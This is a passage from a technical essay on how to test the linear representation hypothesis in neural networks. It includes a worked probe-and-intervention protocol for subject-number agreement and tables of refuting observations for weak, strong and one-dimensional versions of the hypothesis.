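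They derived three predictions and tested them on two models that turn texts into vectors. First, many features of a small SAE should reappear in all larger ones, and about 70% of those in SAEs with 4,096 features did. Second, SAEs trained on different texts should share features, and 26% to 59% matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Third, large SAEs should have both broad features and their narrower parts, even if medium-sized SAEs lose the broad ones.

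The third prediction was the riskiest, because earlier work had suggested that features only become narrower as SAEs grow. In one example, an SAE with 512 features had a feature for texts starting with "a", which detected 96% of texts starting with "ab". The closest match in an SAE with 2,048 features detected only 24% of the "ab" texts, and the closest match in one with 131,072 detected 95%. But this dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use more features at once, so it may have been due mainly to the limit on how many they could use.

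The first prediction would have been hard to refute. The theorem guarantees only that some number of features reappear, and this number depends on an unspecified constant. If the frequency of features falls with the square of their rank, the guaranteed number grows with the square root of the SAE's size. For an SAE of size 4,096, that square root is 64, while the experiment found almost 3,000 reappearing features. If only 5% of features had reappeared, the result would have looked bad for the theory but would not have contradicted the theorem. To make the prediction properly falsifiable, someone would have to state the minimum share before training the SAEs.

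### A complete test for one feature

The example below tests whether a language model linearly represents the number (singular or plural) of a sentence's subject. A model needs this feature to continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is". Thresholds other than the ones in this example would be equally reasonable if researchers published them before looking at the test data.

The claim is that a linear probe can read the subject's number from a named model's 4,096-dimensional activations after layer 16, at the last word before the verb, with an error of at most 5%. The data are 20,000 sentence openings in which singular and plural subjects occur equally often with singular and plural nearest nouns, so guessing from the nearest noun ("cabinet" in the example) is right only half the time. Researchers use 12,000 openings to train the probe, 4,000 to choose its settings and 4,000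 to test it, and no noun appears in more than one set. The model must choose the right verb at least 95% of the time, or it may not encode the feature well enough for the test to be meaningful.

With 4,000 test sentences, the standard error at a 5% error rate is about 0.34 percentage points, so a measured error rate below 4.3% is a pass and one above 5.7% is a failure. If it falls in between, more test sentences are needed.

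The nonlinear probe used for comparison has one hidden layer. To match the two probes in complexity, researchers can use a control task, in which they give every noun an arbitrary label and adjust the probes until both learn these labels equally well. Lee and colleagues describe the control task as a way to separate what a layer contains from what a probe can learn by itself. The claim of linearity also fails if the nonlinear probe's error on the real task is at least 2 percentage points lower than the linear probe's, even if the linear probe passes, because a substantial part of the information is then nonlinear.

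Another control is an untrained copy of the model, with its own choice of penalty. If a linear probe does almost as well there, say within 20 points, the claim may be true but doesn't tell us what the model learned. The original probe must also have at most 10% error on a different construction, such as "The keys that the man lost". In the DINOv3 experiments, a similar change, moving the probe to scenes in a different drawing style, lowered the average correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65.

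For the causal check, researchers first replace the whole activation at the chosen word with one from a sentence whose subject has the other grammatical number. If this changes the verb in fewer than 80% of cases, later layers probably get the number from somewhere else, such as the word "keys" itself, and the check is inconclusive. Otherwise, they subtract the average activation for singular subjects in the training sentences from the average for plural ones. They add this fixed vector, rather than the probe's weights, to the activations in the singular test sentences without changing its length. It has to change the verb at least 80% as often as replacing the whole activation did. A random vector of the same length and a vector for the number of the nearest noun should each change the verb in at most 5% of cases.

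The intervention should be simple, since an unrestricted map could make almost any algorithm appear to fit. But if the linear probe fails, researchers also need a nonlinear intervention to show that the model uses the feature. They can adjust the activation until the nonlinear probe's output changes, as Li and colleagues did for Othello. For a feature with more than two values, they could compare a straight path with a curved one, as Wurgaft and colleagues did for weekdays.

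An intervention on a subspace can have the predicted effect even if the subspace represents a different variable from the one proposed. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* reports a subspace in three language models that seemed to represent whether arithmetic was correct, and intervening on it could correct the models' wrong judgements. But the subspace represented what the model was about to say. On new examples, a probe for the model's own answer was always right, while a probe for the correct answer did no better than chance.

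In the grammar test, the rival explanation is that the probe detects the number of the upcoming verb rather than that of the subject. Researchers can collect another 500 sentences on which the model chooses the wrong verb, so the verb and subject differ in number. The original claim survives if the probe matches the subject on at least 75% of these sentences, and fails if it matches the verb on at least 75%. A defender may then propose that the layer represents the upcoming verb's number, but this is a new hypothesis that has to meet the criteria for a redefinition and pass its own test.

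| Linear probe | Nonlinear rival | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Less than 2 points better | The fixed vector works | The local claim survives, if the checks on new sentences also succeed |
| Passes | Less than 2 points better | Replacing the whole activation works, but the fixed vector does not | The feature is readable, but the claim that this vector controls it is false |
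| Fails | Passes | The nonlinear intervention works | The model uses a feature that is not linearly accessible here |
| Fails | Fails | Any result | The local claim is false, but the layer may not contain the feature at all |

Only the third outcome threatens the strong version, and only if the expected interference is too small to explain it.

### Refuting observations, version by version

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls the strong claim "almost certainly false" for language models. But the claim it rejects also requires every direction to be universal, scalable and separate from the others, so a failure of any one of these requirements would refute it. The table treats such requirements separately. Its strong version lets a feature occupy a small subspace, whose size researchers must fix beforehand, while its one-dimensional version allows only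 a line.

| Version | Refuting observation | Likeliest escape | How to block it | Does such an observation exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak: some features are directions | None in practice; one would have to check every feature of a network and find no direction | "That wasn't one of the features we meant" | Replace "some" with named features, a percentage of a list or a rule such as frequency in the training data | No, and good examples already verify the claim |
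| Strong: every feature a network uses has its own direction or small subspace | A feature that the network uses but no subspace of the agreed size isolates | Redefine the feature, or exclude the network as too small or unusual | Fix the feature, the size of the subspace and the class of networks | Yes in small recurrent networks, where tokens at different positions share the same directions; no equally clear case in a large language model |
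| One-dimensional: every feature has a single line | A feature that the network uses and that does not split into independent or non-co-occurring parts | Count each value, or each coordinate, as a separate feature | Name the variable first, and test whether values between the named ones lie between them in the activations | Yes: the circle of weekdays in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B |
| Additive and scaling: features add, and length means intensity | The vector for one feature changes with the value of another, or a longer vector means a different value | Merge the two features into one, or add a feature for their combination | Fix the list of features and measure intensity independently of length | Yes for scaling in small recurrent networks; in language models, additive predictions leave errors that incomplete labels might explain |
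| Linear accessibility: a linear probe can read every feature a network uses | A finite set of texts on which every linear probe exceeds the tolerance, for a feature that the network uses | Blame interference, or say that the network uses a related variable | Calculate the interference in advance, and compare the variables by intervention | Yes in small recurrent networks; disc colour in Othello fails the linear test, but the network seems to use ownership instead |
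| Strong feature hypothesis: each direction has one meaning, and the full list explains the computation | A direction whose meaning changes with context, or behaviour that no listed feature accounts for | Give the direction a broader label, or say that the list is incomplete | Predict readings in new contexts from the label alone, and state how large the full list should be | Probably: a direction for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B reverses during some conversations, though "true according to the character" might still be a single meaning |
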